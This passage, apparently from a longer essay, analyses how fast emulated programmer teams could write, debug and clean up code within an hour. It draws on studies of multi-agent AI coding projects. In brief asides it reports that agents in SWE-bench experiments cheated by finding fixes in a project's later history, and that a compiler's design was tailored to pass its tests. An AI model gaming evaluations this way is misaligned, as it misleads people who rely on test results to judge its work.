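Even if all the parts fit together, somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. Companies that write code with AI have found this stage hard to speed up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal after ten months, with pull requests per active developer rising from 21 a month to 44, but the load on each reviewer also doubled.

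Meanwhile, the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. Once a person had begun reviewing them, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than others of similar size by the same developer. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from busy reviewers and longer discussions.

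Other data also show that much AI-written code gets little human attention. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may have looked at some of the code without recording a review, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower than 61%.

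*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use got a formal review from a second person. For contributors classed as fleet operators, the share dropped below 30%. That group's share was already about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI tools explain at most part of the difference.

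An emulated team could avoid this shortage, because the operator could move threads from writing to reviewing within seconds. If a careful review takes a quarter as long as writing the code, 80 threads can write while 20 review. The team would write a fifth less new code, and a second thread would read every change, though it would have the same blind spots as the author.

Sending all the code through one trusted reviewer would be much slower than having engineers check their own. In Geng and Neubig's tests on eight libraries, the team passed 60.2% of the tests in 3,689 seconds when the manager reviewed every engineer's code in every round, and 55.1% in 2,244 seconds when the engineers checked their own code. Whether the better result is worth 64% more time depends on how much of the hour is left.

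The last stage is release to users, where the gains from AI have so far been smallest. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, releases rose far less than the amount of code, and the number of projects rose by only 50%. An emulated team could do much of the release work itself, such as packaging the program and writing its documentation. But if ten customers must each try the program for half an hour before release, the team has at most half an hour left to build it and fix whatever they find, even if all ten try it at the same time.

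## Writing new code

A team can divide the work of writing a new program more easily than a small change to an existing one. Anthropic has warned that most coding tasks contain fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) repeats the warning but makes an exception for building a whole codebase, because it involves enough code to split between agents, as companies split large systems between teams.

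### What a team can write at the same time

A new program begins with *requirements*, which describe what it should do. The operator should settle these with the customer before the hour starts.

The *architecture* divides the program into parts and determines how data moves between them. A compiler, for example, splits source code into words and symbols, arranges them in a tree, converts the tree into a simpler intermediate form, improves that form, and turns the result into machine code. Choosing an architecture is hard to divide among threads because each choice affects the others. Several threads could draft rival architectures at once, which might lead to a better one but wouldn't save time.

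An *interface* is an exact agreement about what one part of the program passes to another. Once the interfaces exist, threads can write most of the parts, or *modules*, at the same time, even though the modules will run one after another. For example, the module that builds the tree needs symbols, but a thread can write it before the module that produces them exists, as long as the threads writing the two modules know what a symbol will look like.

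*Integration* means joining the modules and getting the whole program to work, and much of it is sequential. If the program crashes while reading its first file, the team has to repair the crash and run the program again before it can find faults in the last stage.

Integration goes faster if each module has already passed its own tests. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a programmer who has written several industrial compilers, illustrates this with a compiler of 351 files. If each file had a 99% chance of being right at the first attempt, all 351 would be right only 2.9% of the time. At 90% per file, success would be practically impossible. But even at 90%, a group of 11 files would all be right 31% of the time, and 13 attempts at the group would give a 99% chance of at least one success. Programmers would need separate tests for the group to identify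 the successful attempt. In practice, they repair a faulty file instead of starting again, so the real odds are better.

### A worked example

Suppose the hundred threads in the reference case have to write a new program. All the figures in the table are assumptions, and those for a real project could be several times higher or lower.

| Stage | Threads at work | Subjective hours per thread | Test cycles in sequence | Real time | Thread-hours |
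|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design (architecture and interfaces) | 1 | 300 | 0 | 18 min | 300 |
| Modules, one per thread | 100 | 200 | 0 | 12 min | 20,000 |
| Integration, with an hour of thought after each test | 1 | 40 | 40 | 22.4 min | 40 |
| Total | | | | 52.4 min | 20,340 |

The team finishes with 7.6 minutes to spare and does about ten of the fifty work-years of thinking in the raw budget. At 50 lines per eight-hour day, each module would have 1,250 lines and the whole program would have 125,000.

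One thread working alone would need 20.7 hours of real time, so a hundred threads are about 24 times as fast. This is a large speedup by the standards of AI agents. Willison (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that can direct up to 100 copies of itself, claimed that using these copies cut task time by a factor of up to 4.5.

No stage can start until the one before it is finished, so rescheduling can't shorten the job. For 40 of the 52 minutes, 99 threads are idle. They could write tests during the design stage and review code during integration, which would improve the program but not necessarily finish it sooner. An operator with a second project could have them work on that instead.

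The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Design | Modules | Integration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 min | 12 min | 22.4 min | 52.4 min |
| 50% more module time, for discussion | 18 min | 18 min | 22.4 min | 58.4 min |
| One module takes twice as long as the others | 18 min | 24 min | 22.4 min | 64.4 min |
| 200 threads, with each module cut in half | 18 min | 6 min | 22.4 min | 46.4 min |
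| Test cycle of 15 seconds | 18 min | 12 min | 12.4 min | 42.4 min |
| Speed-up of 10,000 | 1.8 min | 1.2 min | 20.2 min | 23.2 min |
| Unlimited speed-up | 0 | 0 | 20 min | 20 min |

More threads shorten only the module stage, and only if the modules can be divided further. Dividing them also adds interfaces that can go wrong. Each round of integration takes 33.6 seconds, so 11 extra rounds would cancel the 6 minutes saved by adding a second hundred threads.

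The number of integration rounds is also the hardest figure to predict. The job fits in the hour with 53 rounds but not with 54. The 12-minute estimate for modules is optimistic too, because it is based on no thread having to wait for its own module's tests. If every thread had to wait for 15 such tests, the waiting would use up nearly all the spare time.

A bad architecture would do more damage than any of these. If the team discovers after 30 minutes that its modules can't do what the customer needs, starting over brings the total to 82.4 minutes. The team might therefore be wise to spend the spare time on design, which would give the designer another 126 subjective hours. Or ten threads could each design the program in the first 18 minutes and then pick the best design. This would use 2,700 more thread-hours, which the team has plenty of, and choosing would take some additional real time.

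### A C compiler by sixteen agents

Standard tests of AI coding agents offer little evidence about jobs like this. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) observes that most of them evaluate a single agent's repairs or code quality, not whether a team can start from requirements, divide the work and deliver a complete system. The evidence on very large programs comes mainly from companies that sell coding agents and benefit from impressive results, but two of them published their code, so outsiders could check it.

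In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler. They worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's own time. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, close to the size of the program in the worked example.

The agents had no manager and didn't message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software for merging changes forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work into the main version, and a new session took over using its predecessors' notes. Some agents had permanent roles, such as removing duplicate code, criticising the design or writing documentation.

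Carlini spent most of his effort on tests, because an unsupervised agent will solve the wrong problem if the tests check the wrong thing. Dividing the work was trivial while many tests were failing for separate reasons, since each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, where all 16 agents hit the same bugs.

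To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had a different sample, which stayed the same from run to run, so the agent would notice if a test that used to pass began to fail. This would suit an emulated team well. If a hundred threads each ran a random tenth of the tests, the chance that none of them ran a particular test would be about 3 in 100,000. A thread could still break something outside its own sample, and would find out only after another thread had merged the change and run its tests.

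The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, the standard free compiler, for one part of the Linux start-up code, and its own tools for the last steps of producing a program were still faulty. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. New features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked, so he added stricter automatic checks near the end of the project.

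Outside reviewers thought the compiler's structure was better than its results. Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, found in *The Claude C Compiler* that the first major commit had set out the basic architecture in one go, much as a single thread does in the worked example. He called the result a competent textbook implementation of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce, but thought several design choices served to pass the tests and wouldn't generalise well to other code. Shape of Code found the source surprisingly well organised, but the compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data records.

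harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compared the compiler with GCC on two large programs. It compiled all 2,844 of the Linux kernel's C files without an error, but joining them into one program then failed with 40,784 errors. Each file had looked fine on its own, and the faults appeared only at integration. Carlini had produced a kernel that boots, using GCC's tools for the last steps, so the outcome may depend on the set-up.

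The second program, the database SQLite, gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes on a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds when GCC had compiled it without optimisation. The ratio of 737 is somewhat misleading, because one of the 42 operations took about 98% of the time. Without that operation, the run would have been roughly 12 times slower than GCC's version. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* used a different program and found the compiler's output 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised code and 2.76 times slower than its optimised code.

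Shape of Code built the compiler from source in 17.5 seconds, which would leave 12.5 seconds of the worked example's 30-second cycle for tests. That might be enough for a sample of small tests. Compiling the kernel's C files took 42.5 minutes on six virtual processors, so a team that needed this test after every change could complete only one round in the hour. The compilation used 192 minutes of processor time, which would fit into 30 seconds on about 385 processors if it could be divided perfectly.

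Anthropic's agents had help that programmers writing something new usually lack. The C language has a detailed written standard, large test suites already existed, and GCC could supply the right answer for almost any input. Lattner also argues that the model had learned from the code of earlier compilers and reproduced their design, and he saw nothing novel in it. Emulated programmers who had never written a compiler would have to learn much of this first, but they might do better than the agents at a program for which nobody has written a textbook.

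### A web browser by hundreds of agents

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, attempted a larger project, a web browser called FastRender. Its engineer Wilson Lin had started the browser as a side project, and Cursor turned it into an experiment in running many agents at once. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that hundreds of agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. They used trillions of tokens, but Lin doesn't give the cost. In an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), he said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with about 300 on each machine.

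At first, all the agents had equal status and used locks in a shared file to claim tasks. They held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Without locks, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, since no agent was responsible for them.

The arrangement that worked was a hierarchy in which a planner divides the browser into areas and can appoint further planners to subdivide them. Workers carry out single tasks without communicating with each other, and report to the planner that assigned each task. Lin told Willison that most commits had no merge conflicts because the planners kept the tasks from overlapping. Carlini's 16 agents, which chose their own tasks, often had merge conflicts.

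In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes two rules that slowed Cursor's system. For a while, every change had to pass through one agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, which became an obvious bottleneck with hundreds of workers. Every commit also had to be free of errors, so a single mistake stopped the whole team while many agents rushed to fix it at once. Cursor dropped both rules and accepted a small, steady rate of errors. Lin suggests a final round of repairs before release. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits an hour.

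An emulated team could also leave small faults unfixed while it writes modules, but it would still have to run test cycles one after another during the final repairs. This moves the waiting from the module stage to integration, so it saves time only if the team can repair many small faults together.

Compilation became another limit because hundreds of agents compiled the browser at once on the same machine, and the disk couldn't keep up. In a later run, agents restructured the program into many self-contained packages that could be compiled separately. They spent far less time waiting, and throughput rose severalfold. The designer of a new program could avoid much of this waiting by dividing the program from the start into modules that don't need rebuilding when another module changes.

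Cursor also made the mistake that would set an emulated team back the most. The first version of the browser, which didn't support JavaScript (the language that makes web pages interactive), had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions. They also didn't specify which outside software the agents could use, so the agents borrowed a page layout library that he would have preferred them to write. One agent needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished theirs, so it brought in an existing one as a stopgap. An emulated programmer might well use the same stopgap, but would be more likely to realise that "from scratch" ruled out borrowing the layout code.

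Critics soon questioned whether the browser worked at all. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports 34 errors from an attempt to compile the published code. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and Cursor had offered no working version that others could test. Three days later, after Cursor had added instructions, Willison built the browser without trouble. It showed Google's home page and his own site mostly correctly, with some misplaced icons and a garbled tab name. JavaScript was off because the agents had disabled it while they worked on the engine.

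Both accounts can be right, since a team that tolerates errors in each commit may publish a version that doesn't compile and repair it a few days later. But if a one-hour job ends before the repairs are finished, the customer gets a million lines of code that won't run. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes the chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works".

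### Whether lines of code measure work

The critic who had failed to compile Cursor's browser, embedding-shapes, then built a smaller one. According to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), they directed a single agent for three days. The resulting 20,000 lines of code display ordinary web pages and use no outside Rust packages. Cursor's browser had grown to about 1.6 million lines by then.

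| Project | Agents | Time | Reported cost | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | about 100,000 | Compiles many large programs, but the output can be very slow |
| Cursor's browser | hundreds, about 2,000 at peak | about a week for the longest run | none given | about 1.6 million | Displays pages with visible faults, JavaScript switched off |
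| One-agent browser | 1, directed by a person | 3 days | none given | 20,000 | Displays pages, with some images missing |

The two browsers aren't equivalent, since Cursor's agents were also working on a JavaScript engine and on many details of the web standards that the smaller browser leaves out. But Cursor's code is eighty times as long, and the difference a visitor to Willison's site would see is much smaller than that. Some of the extra work probably went into features that few people need, since Lin found that vague instructions led agents to spend a lot of effort on obscure parts of the standards.

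Code can also be useless without looking it. Shape of Code found that the C compiler contains code for a standard optimisation, which avoids calculating the same thing twice, but the optimisation never takes effect in the programs it compiles. That code still adds to the line count, whereas the agent that removed duplicate code did useful work that reduced it.

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* lists three of Cursor's other experiments: an Excel clone with 1.6 million lines of code, a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million, and a tool that helps code editors understand Java with 550,000. All three were still in progress, and we can't tell from the line counts whether any of them worked. The 125,000 lines in the worked example are likewise only a rough guide to the size of the job.

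Passing tests is a better measure, but a team can end up writing code to suit the tests it knows. The C compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but soon after its release, users on freshly installed Linux systems found that it couldn't compile the "hello world" example in its own instructions because it looked for two standard files in the wrong place. An operator could guard against this by keeping some tests secret until the team believes it has finished. In the worked example, the team could use the spare 7.6 minutes to run those tests and fix about a dozen of the faults they reveal, if it had to fix them one at a time.

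## Debugging

Most of the 40 integration rounds in the worked example would be debugging, in which a thread has to find out why the program failed a test and fix it. Debugging requires running the program often, so a fast mind gains less from its speed here than when writing new code.

### How much of programmers' time it takes

Estimates of debugging time depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In logs of editor activity, programmers spend about 14% of their active time in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so its user can inspect it, but many people debug without one. Programmers report spending 20% to 60% of their working time debugging.

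Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, cite both figures and add their own measurement. They watched 30 hours of live-streamed work by 11 professional developers on open-source projects such as Firefox, and timed each fault from when the developer noticed it or began work on it until they fixed it or gave up. Debugging took 48% of the average session, ranging from 13% to 95%. Even developers who had set out to add features spent 40% of their time on faults they had just introduced. The sample is small, and people may work differently in front of an audience.

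Those fresh faults took 6 minutes each on average, while reported faults took 51. Of the 89 faults in the study, 25 accounted for 80% of the debugging time. A team with one hour should therefore worry more about the few hard faults than about the total number.

The longest quarter of the episodes lasted 32 minutes on average, and the developer tested the program about 12 times in each. If a thread in the reference case worked the same way, its thinking would take less than two seconds and its 12 test cycles six minutes. A living programmer with the same tools would need about 33 minutes, so a speed-up of 1,000 makes this kind of debugging only about five times as fast. To speed it up further, the thread would have to run fewer tests.

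### Five steps

Suppose a shop's program sometimes charges a customer twice. The team has to *reproduce* the fault by making it happen on demand, then *locate* the code responsible, *explain* why it charges twice, *repair* it, and *check* that the repair works and breaks nothing else.

| Step | Faster thought | More threads | More machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Helps only to work out the conditions | Little help | Help a lot with random faults, but not with faults that need one long run |
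| Locate | Helps a lot if reading is enough | Can read different parts of the code | Help, but with sharply falling returns |
| Explain | Helps a lot | Can pursue rival explanations | Little help |
| Repair | Helps a lot | Can try rival repairs | Can test rival repairs at the same time |
| Check | Hardly helps | Can write extra tests | Help until only the longest test remains |

Reproducing a fault often takes information from outside the team. In Alaboudi and LaToza's sample, half of the attempts to fix reported faults ended without a repair, because the developer either needed more information to reproduce the fault or put the job off. If a thread asks the shop for details and the reply takes ten minutes, the thread waits 167 subjective hours. The operator should collect error logs and failing inputs before the hour starts.

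Explaining a fault takes little machine time and can prevent other faults. Regehr's *claude c compiler* records repairs to a copy of the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. According to one note, the compiler treated converting a 32-bit number from unsigned to signed as needing no instruction, which is a mistake on a processor that keeps such numbers in 64-bit registers. A programmer who understands this can search the code for similar conversions without running anything.

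*SWE-Lego* (2026) trained AI agents built on small open models to repair faults in real projects, and sorted their failures at each stage of training. At first, 39% of failures came from not reproducing the fault. That problem disappeared after one pass through the training data, but many agents then ran out of steps before finishing. By the end of training, the main problems were looking in the wrong place and writing an incorrect repair.

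### Searching for the change that introduced a fault

A fault is much easier to understand if the team knows which change introduced it, because a single change usually involves little code. If a program worked last year and fails now, a programmer can test the version halfway between. If that version fails, the fault is in the earlier half of the changes, and otherwise it is in the later half. Repeating this until one change remains is called *bisection*.

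A 2009 account of Git's bisection command, included in the documentation of Git, which many programmers use to record changes, quotes the Linux developer Ingo Molnar. He could complete a search of about 15 steps in 20 to 30 minutes with a fully automatic process. Before he had such tools, he preferred to spend days reading the kernel's output.

A team with many computers can test several versions at once. If it runs *p* tests at a time, it can divide the changes into *p* + 1 groups and learn which group contains the fault. With *n* changes, the search takes

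log *n* / log(*p* + 1) rounds, rounded up

Lecture notes from the University of Delaware give almost the same formula for searching a sorted list with *p* processors. No other choice of versions can do better in the worst case, because *p* tests can separate the versions into at most *p* + 1 groups. Räcke's *Lower Bounds* states a limit of the same form for parallel search in general.

The table applies the formula to a million changes and a test that takes five minutes.

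| Tests at a time | Rounds | Real time | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 min | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 30 min | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 15 min | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 10 min | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 5 min | 999,999 |

Running 99 tests at a time cuts the candidates from a million to 10,000, then to 100, then to one. This is less than seven times as fast as running one test at a time, because the number of rounds falls only with the logarithm of *p* + 1. The gain still matters, because a team that runs one five-minute test at a time can fit 12 rounds into the hour, enough to search only 4,096 changes. The entire gain comes from the machines that run the tests. One thread could start all 99, and the other threads would add nothing unless they read code in the meantime.

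Ordinary bisection treats every change as equally likely to have caused a fault. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,172 bug reports for the Linux kernel, the compiler GCC and the database MariaDB, and found that the newest 0.69% of changes caused half of the faults, on average across the three projects. Its method tests the version that divides the probability in half, rather than the number of changes, then switches to ordinary bisection after a few steps. In simulated searches, this reduced the average number of tests from 17.1 to 12.7. One GCC fault took 10 tests instead of 18. The method did worse on old faults, such as one introduced in 2013 and reported in 2020, which took 21 tests instead of 17.

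Knowing where faults tend to be is less useful to a team with 99 test machines. Suppose the same pattern holds among a million changes, and the team uses 69 of its 100 groups for the newest 6,900 changes. Half of the searches then end after two rounds. But the groups of older changes have to be larger, so about a quarter of searches need a fourth round. The average search time falls only from 15 minutes to just under 14.

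Some versions won't build. According to Git's documentation, broken versions tend to occur in runs, because one change breaks the build and nobody fixes it until many changes later. If the fault came in during such a run, the search ends with a list of candidate changes rather than a single one. A team that tolerates broken commits to save time, as Cursor's agents did, may lose time in this search.

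### A random fault and a three-hour fault

So far we have assumed that a test shows the fault every time, within five minutes. Two harder faults show how much the search depends on why a fault is slow to appear.

Suppose a program crashes at random, on average once per hour of running. A hundred machines running it at once should produce the first crash after about 36 seconds. They have a 95% chance of producing at least one crash within 108 seconds, while a single machine would need three hours to reach the same chance. In ten minutes, the team would see about 17 crashes.

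Several crashes are more useful than one. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) describes a way to find the causes of flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. The method ranks each statement in the program by how many flaky and how many stable tests execute it, which requires both passing and failing runs.

The hundred machines must be separate computers, or at least not slow each other down. *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation* (2026) reports tests of the software that gives web pages access to a graphics chip. In one comparison, six tests running at once reached a combined 131 distinct places in the code, while a single test reached 195, probably because the six competed for the same resources and got less done before each query timed out.

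Bisection takes much longer for the random crash, because a version that keeps running may still contain the fault. A version must run on the hundred machines for 191 seconds without crashing before the programmer can be 99.5% sure that it's free of the fault. A search of 20 rounds in which half the versions crash would take about 38 minutes, not counting builds. Testing several versions at once wouldn't help, because each would have fewer machines and need a longer run. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, by Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, describes a search method for use with unreliable tests, developed at Google and evaluated on more than 13,000 test failures. The method treats each result as evidence instead of proof, and takes into account which changes are most likely to contain the fault.

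Suppose the program always crashes, but only after three hours of continuous running. After an hour, a hundred machines would each be one hour into the run, and none would have crashed. No number of threads or machines can reproduce this fault within the hour by running the program normally.

The team might be able to make the program crash sooner. If the program spends most of the three hours waiting for timers, a simulated clock can skip the waits. If it computes the whole time, the team needs a machine more than six times as fast to fit in two runs within the hour, one to show the fault and another to check the repair. If an operator had saved the program's state 2 hours and 55 minutes into an earlier run, the team could restart it from there as often as necessary.

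Otherwise, a thread has to guess the cause and design a faster test for it. For example, the program might fail to release memory it no longer needs. If it steadily fills 8 gigabytes in three hours, it should crash after 22.5 minutes when limited to 1 gigabyte. If the crash happens because a counter grows too large, the thread can start the counter just below its limit and see the crash at once.

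Reading the code is the best source of such guesses. At ten lines a minute, one thread could read all 125,000 lines of the worked example in 208 subjective hours, or 12.5 minutes of real time. A hundred threads could divide the reading and finish in less than 8 seconds, but none of them would have read the whole program. If the bug comes from an interaction between two distant parts, a single thread that has read everything may be more likely to notice it.

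Even if the explanation is right, the team can't run the repaired program for three hours before the end of the hour. The team can show that its quick test no longer fails, but the customer will have to find out whether there was a second cause.

### How a trusted compiler split one fault into many

Carlini's 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because it was a single test that either passed or failed. Each agent fixed the fault that had stopped the kernel and then overwrote the others' changes.

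Carlini solved the problem by using GCC as a reference. A new test program randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, at least one of those files was at fault, and the agent could narrow the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead.

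Splitting the single large test into many smaller ones let the agents work on different faults at the same time. Suppose the compiler miscompiles 50 files scattered through the kernel. An agent testing a random sixteenth of the kernel's files would get about three of them, and two agents would seldom get the same three.

Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together. Carlini found these pairs with *delta debugging*, which removes parts of a failing case and retests it until only the parts needed for the failure remain. The 2,844 C files that harshanu.space compiled form about four million possible pairs, but two searches can find a faulty pair without trying them all. The first puts the files in order and finds the shortest list, counting from the beginning, that makes the kernel fail. The last file on that list belongs to the pair. The second search,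 with that file always included, finds its partner. Each search takes 12 rounds with one test at a time, or 2 rounds with 99 at a time. If one test took five minutes, the two searches together would take two hours with one test at a time, or 20 minutes with 99.

An emulated team could use the same method whenever it had a second program that did the same job correctly. There is usually no such program for a new kind of software, but the team could use an older version that worked. It could combine modules from the old and new versions to find which new module causes the failure, as long as the interfaces between the modules had not changed.

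### How far thought replaces runs

Reasoning can reduce the number of test runs by ruling out some results in advance. Delta debugging usually assumes that if part of a program causes a failure, any larger part containing it will fail too. This isn't always true, so a tool that always relies on the assumption may skip tests it needs, while one that ignores it runs many unnecessary tests. In *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, Tao and Xue (2025) used earlier test results to estimate how well the assumption held for each program, and skipped tests that were probably redundant. This cut processing time by 59% compared with one existing tool and 22% compared with another, and produced slightly smaller final programs.

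Extra processors have had less consistent results. *QuickerCheck* (2024) tried using them to speed up the search for a smaller input that still makes a program fail. With more processors, more of the searches became slower, while the rest gained much more speed. Extra processors can't help when every attempt to shrink the input succeeds, because each attempt starts from the result of the one before.

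A thread can also learn more from each run. Alaboudi and LaToza found that when developers inspected a running program, they used logs 70% of the time and a debugger the rest. Suppose a fault has 1,000 possible causes. With a test that only passes or fails, the thread needs 10 runs to find the right one. If it first spends a few subjective hours adding log messages, so that each run distinguishes 32 groups of causes, it needs only 2 runs. With a test cycle of 30 seconds, that saves four minutes of real time, and even ten subjective hours of preparation would take only 36 real seconds.

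In the search through a million changes, reading the changes could replace a whole round of testing. After the first five-minute round, 10,000 changes remain. A hundred threads, spending five subjective minutes on each change, can read them all in 30 real seconds. They then choose the 49 changes most likely to have caused the fault and simultaneously test the program just before and just after each one. If the faulty change is among the 49, the search ends after 10.5 minutes instead of 15. Otherwise, it could take 20.5 minutes. Reading saves time on average if the threads have more than a 55% chance of including the faulty change.

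AI agents already do this kind of reading. The agent in *AgenticSZZ* (2026) gets a ranked list of changes that may have introduced a fault, and reads the altered code to find the one that did. It is limited to three such readings per case to save money, and is told that more would bring diminishing returns. A thread that waits 83 subjective hours for a test would not need this limit.

Some faults are hard to recognise even when a programmer is looking right at them. Molnar said that bisection let him solve kernel faults he would never otherwise have tried to debug. Before he used bisection, he could only send other developers a description of the crash and hope that someone had an idea. A thread with 1,000 subjective hours has far more patience than he had, but it might still read the faulty line several times without seeing anything wrong.

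### Several repairs at once

Once a team has located a fault, several threads can each write a repair, and the team can keep the best one. Researchers have tested this with AI agents on real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, usually using a second model, called a verifier, to pick the most promising repair.

| System | Attempts | Solved with one attempt | Solved with the chosen attempt |
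|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-World* (2026), 32 billion parameters | 8 | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| *SWE-Lego*, 32 billion parameters | 16 | 52.6% | 58.8% |
| *SWE-Lego*, 8 billion parameters | 16 | 42.2% | 49.6% |

If eight attempts were independent and the verifier always chose correctly, a 55% success rate would rise to 99.8%. The actual gains are much smaller because a model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again, and because verifiers make mistakes. Copies of one programmer would also tend to repeat the same misunderstandings.

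Results depend heavily on which verifier chooses among the attempts. In *SWE-World*, the verifier predicts what the tests would report before judging an attempt. Two other verifiers, choosing among the same eight attempts, reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. *SWE-Lego* tested one verifier that made worse choices when it had more repairs to compare. *SWE-Replay* (2026) warns that models' scores are often overconfident, and attributes much of the success of parallel attempts to agents' ability to run code to see whether it works.

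An emulated team could run the real tests on every attempt at once, so it would need a verifier only to choose among repairs that pass. It could also combine repairs. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model that reads several candidate repairs, summarises how they differ and writes a new one. The model's results improved as the number of candidates grew.

These experiments used fairly small open models, and the figures depend on how strictly the researchers prevented cheating. Some agents found the correct fix in the project's later history. When *SWE-Lego* removed that history, the larger model's single-attempt success rate fell from 57.6% to 52.6%.

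Longer attempts can help as much as additional ones. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the limit on an agent's steps from 25 to 150, and its best model reached 61.4%. *SWE-Lego* compared longer attempts with additional attempts over the same amount of real time. More steps helped most at first, because the agent could see the results of its changes and correct them. After about 100 to 140 steps, the agent had usually either succeeded or got stuck, and additional attempts helped more than additional steps.

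For an emulated programmer, each of those corrections takes a test cycle, while parallel attempts can share one. If a repair has a 50% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a thread that tries one at a time needs two cycles on average. Five threads that test their repairs together have a 97% chance of success in the first cycle. With a 30-second cycle, this saves about half a minute per fault, which adds up if the team has to fix dozens of faults one after another. Testing in parallel saves no time if all five threads have misunderstood the fault in the same way.

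## Cleaning up existing code

A program that passes all its tests may still be hard to work on. *Cleanup* means changes meant to make a program easier to understand, maintain or extend without changing its behaviour. Programmers rename things, remove dead code (code that no longer does anything), add missing tests, and add types, which tell the compiler what kind of data each value holds. They also replace old libraries with newer ones, and sometimes translate a whole program into another language.

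Cleaning up code involves fewer decisions than writing new code, because the existing program already determines what the cleaned-up version should do. A thread that isn't sure whether it has changed the program's behavior can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the outputs.

### Edits that threads can make separately

Many cleanups consist of thousands of small, similar edits. If a library renames a function, every file that calls it needs the same correction, and a hundred threads can each take a hundredth of the files with hardly any discussion.

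Google makes changes like this every day. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* reports that Google's infrastructure teams routinely need to change hundreds of thousands of references to an old name or function. A single change of that size would overload the tools and run into constant merge conflicts, so a program called Rosie splits it by project, tests each piece, sends it to a reviewer and submits it. Google submits thousands of these pieces a day. The largest series removed more than a billion lines of code in three days, most of them from an obsolete part of the codebase that had moved elsewhere.

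Scripts do nearly all of this editing. Wright's rule of thumb is that beyond 500 edits, an engineer usually saves time by learning the automatic tools. If one emulated thread needs 20 subjective hours to write a script that edits 10,000 files, it finishes in 72 real seconds. A hundred threads editing the files by hand, at 15 subjective minutes per file, need 90 seconds. The other 99 threads are therefore useful only when each file needs some judgement.

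### Edits that affect one another

Cleanup is harder to divide when it changes an interface that many files share. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing Joda, an old Java library for dates and times, with Java's own. Most Joda types have an exact counterpart in the new library, but an "interval", which has a fixed start and end, does not. Engineers therefore have to rework every function that uses an interval and every interface that passes one on, and changing a widely used interface can affect hundreds of files.

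Google's system groups files that depend on each other and gives each group whole to a language model. Where a group borders on code that nobody is changing yet, the system adds functions that convert between the old and new types. Lead engineers estimated that this cut the time spent on small groups by about 89%. Huge groups still required careful ordering. An emulated team could use the same conversion functions to let threads work in any order, but it would then have to remove the functions in a second cleanup.

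Some dependencies are also hard to find. Google's advertising system stored many kinds of ID number as 32-bit integers, which Google expected to outgrow. An ID looked like any other integer in the code, so a simple search couldn't find every place that needed changing. The engineers used tools that followed references to references, but still had to judge many ambiguous cases themselves.

Redesign is the hardest kind of cleanup to divide among threads, because they can't move code into a new structure until somebody has decided what that structure should be. Threads writing a new program have to wait for its architecture in the same way.

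### Ten thousand files in an hour

Suppose the team in the reference case has to clean up 10,000 files, and each file takes a programmer 15 subjective minutes. The work totals 2,500 thread-hours, or 25 subjective hours per thread, which takes 90 real seconds.

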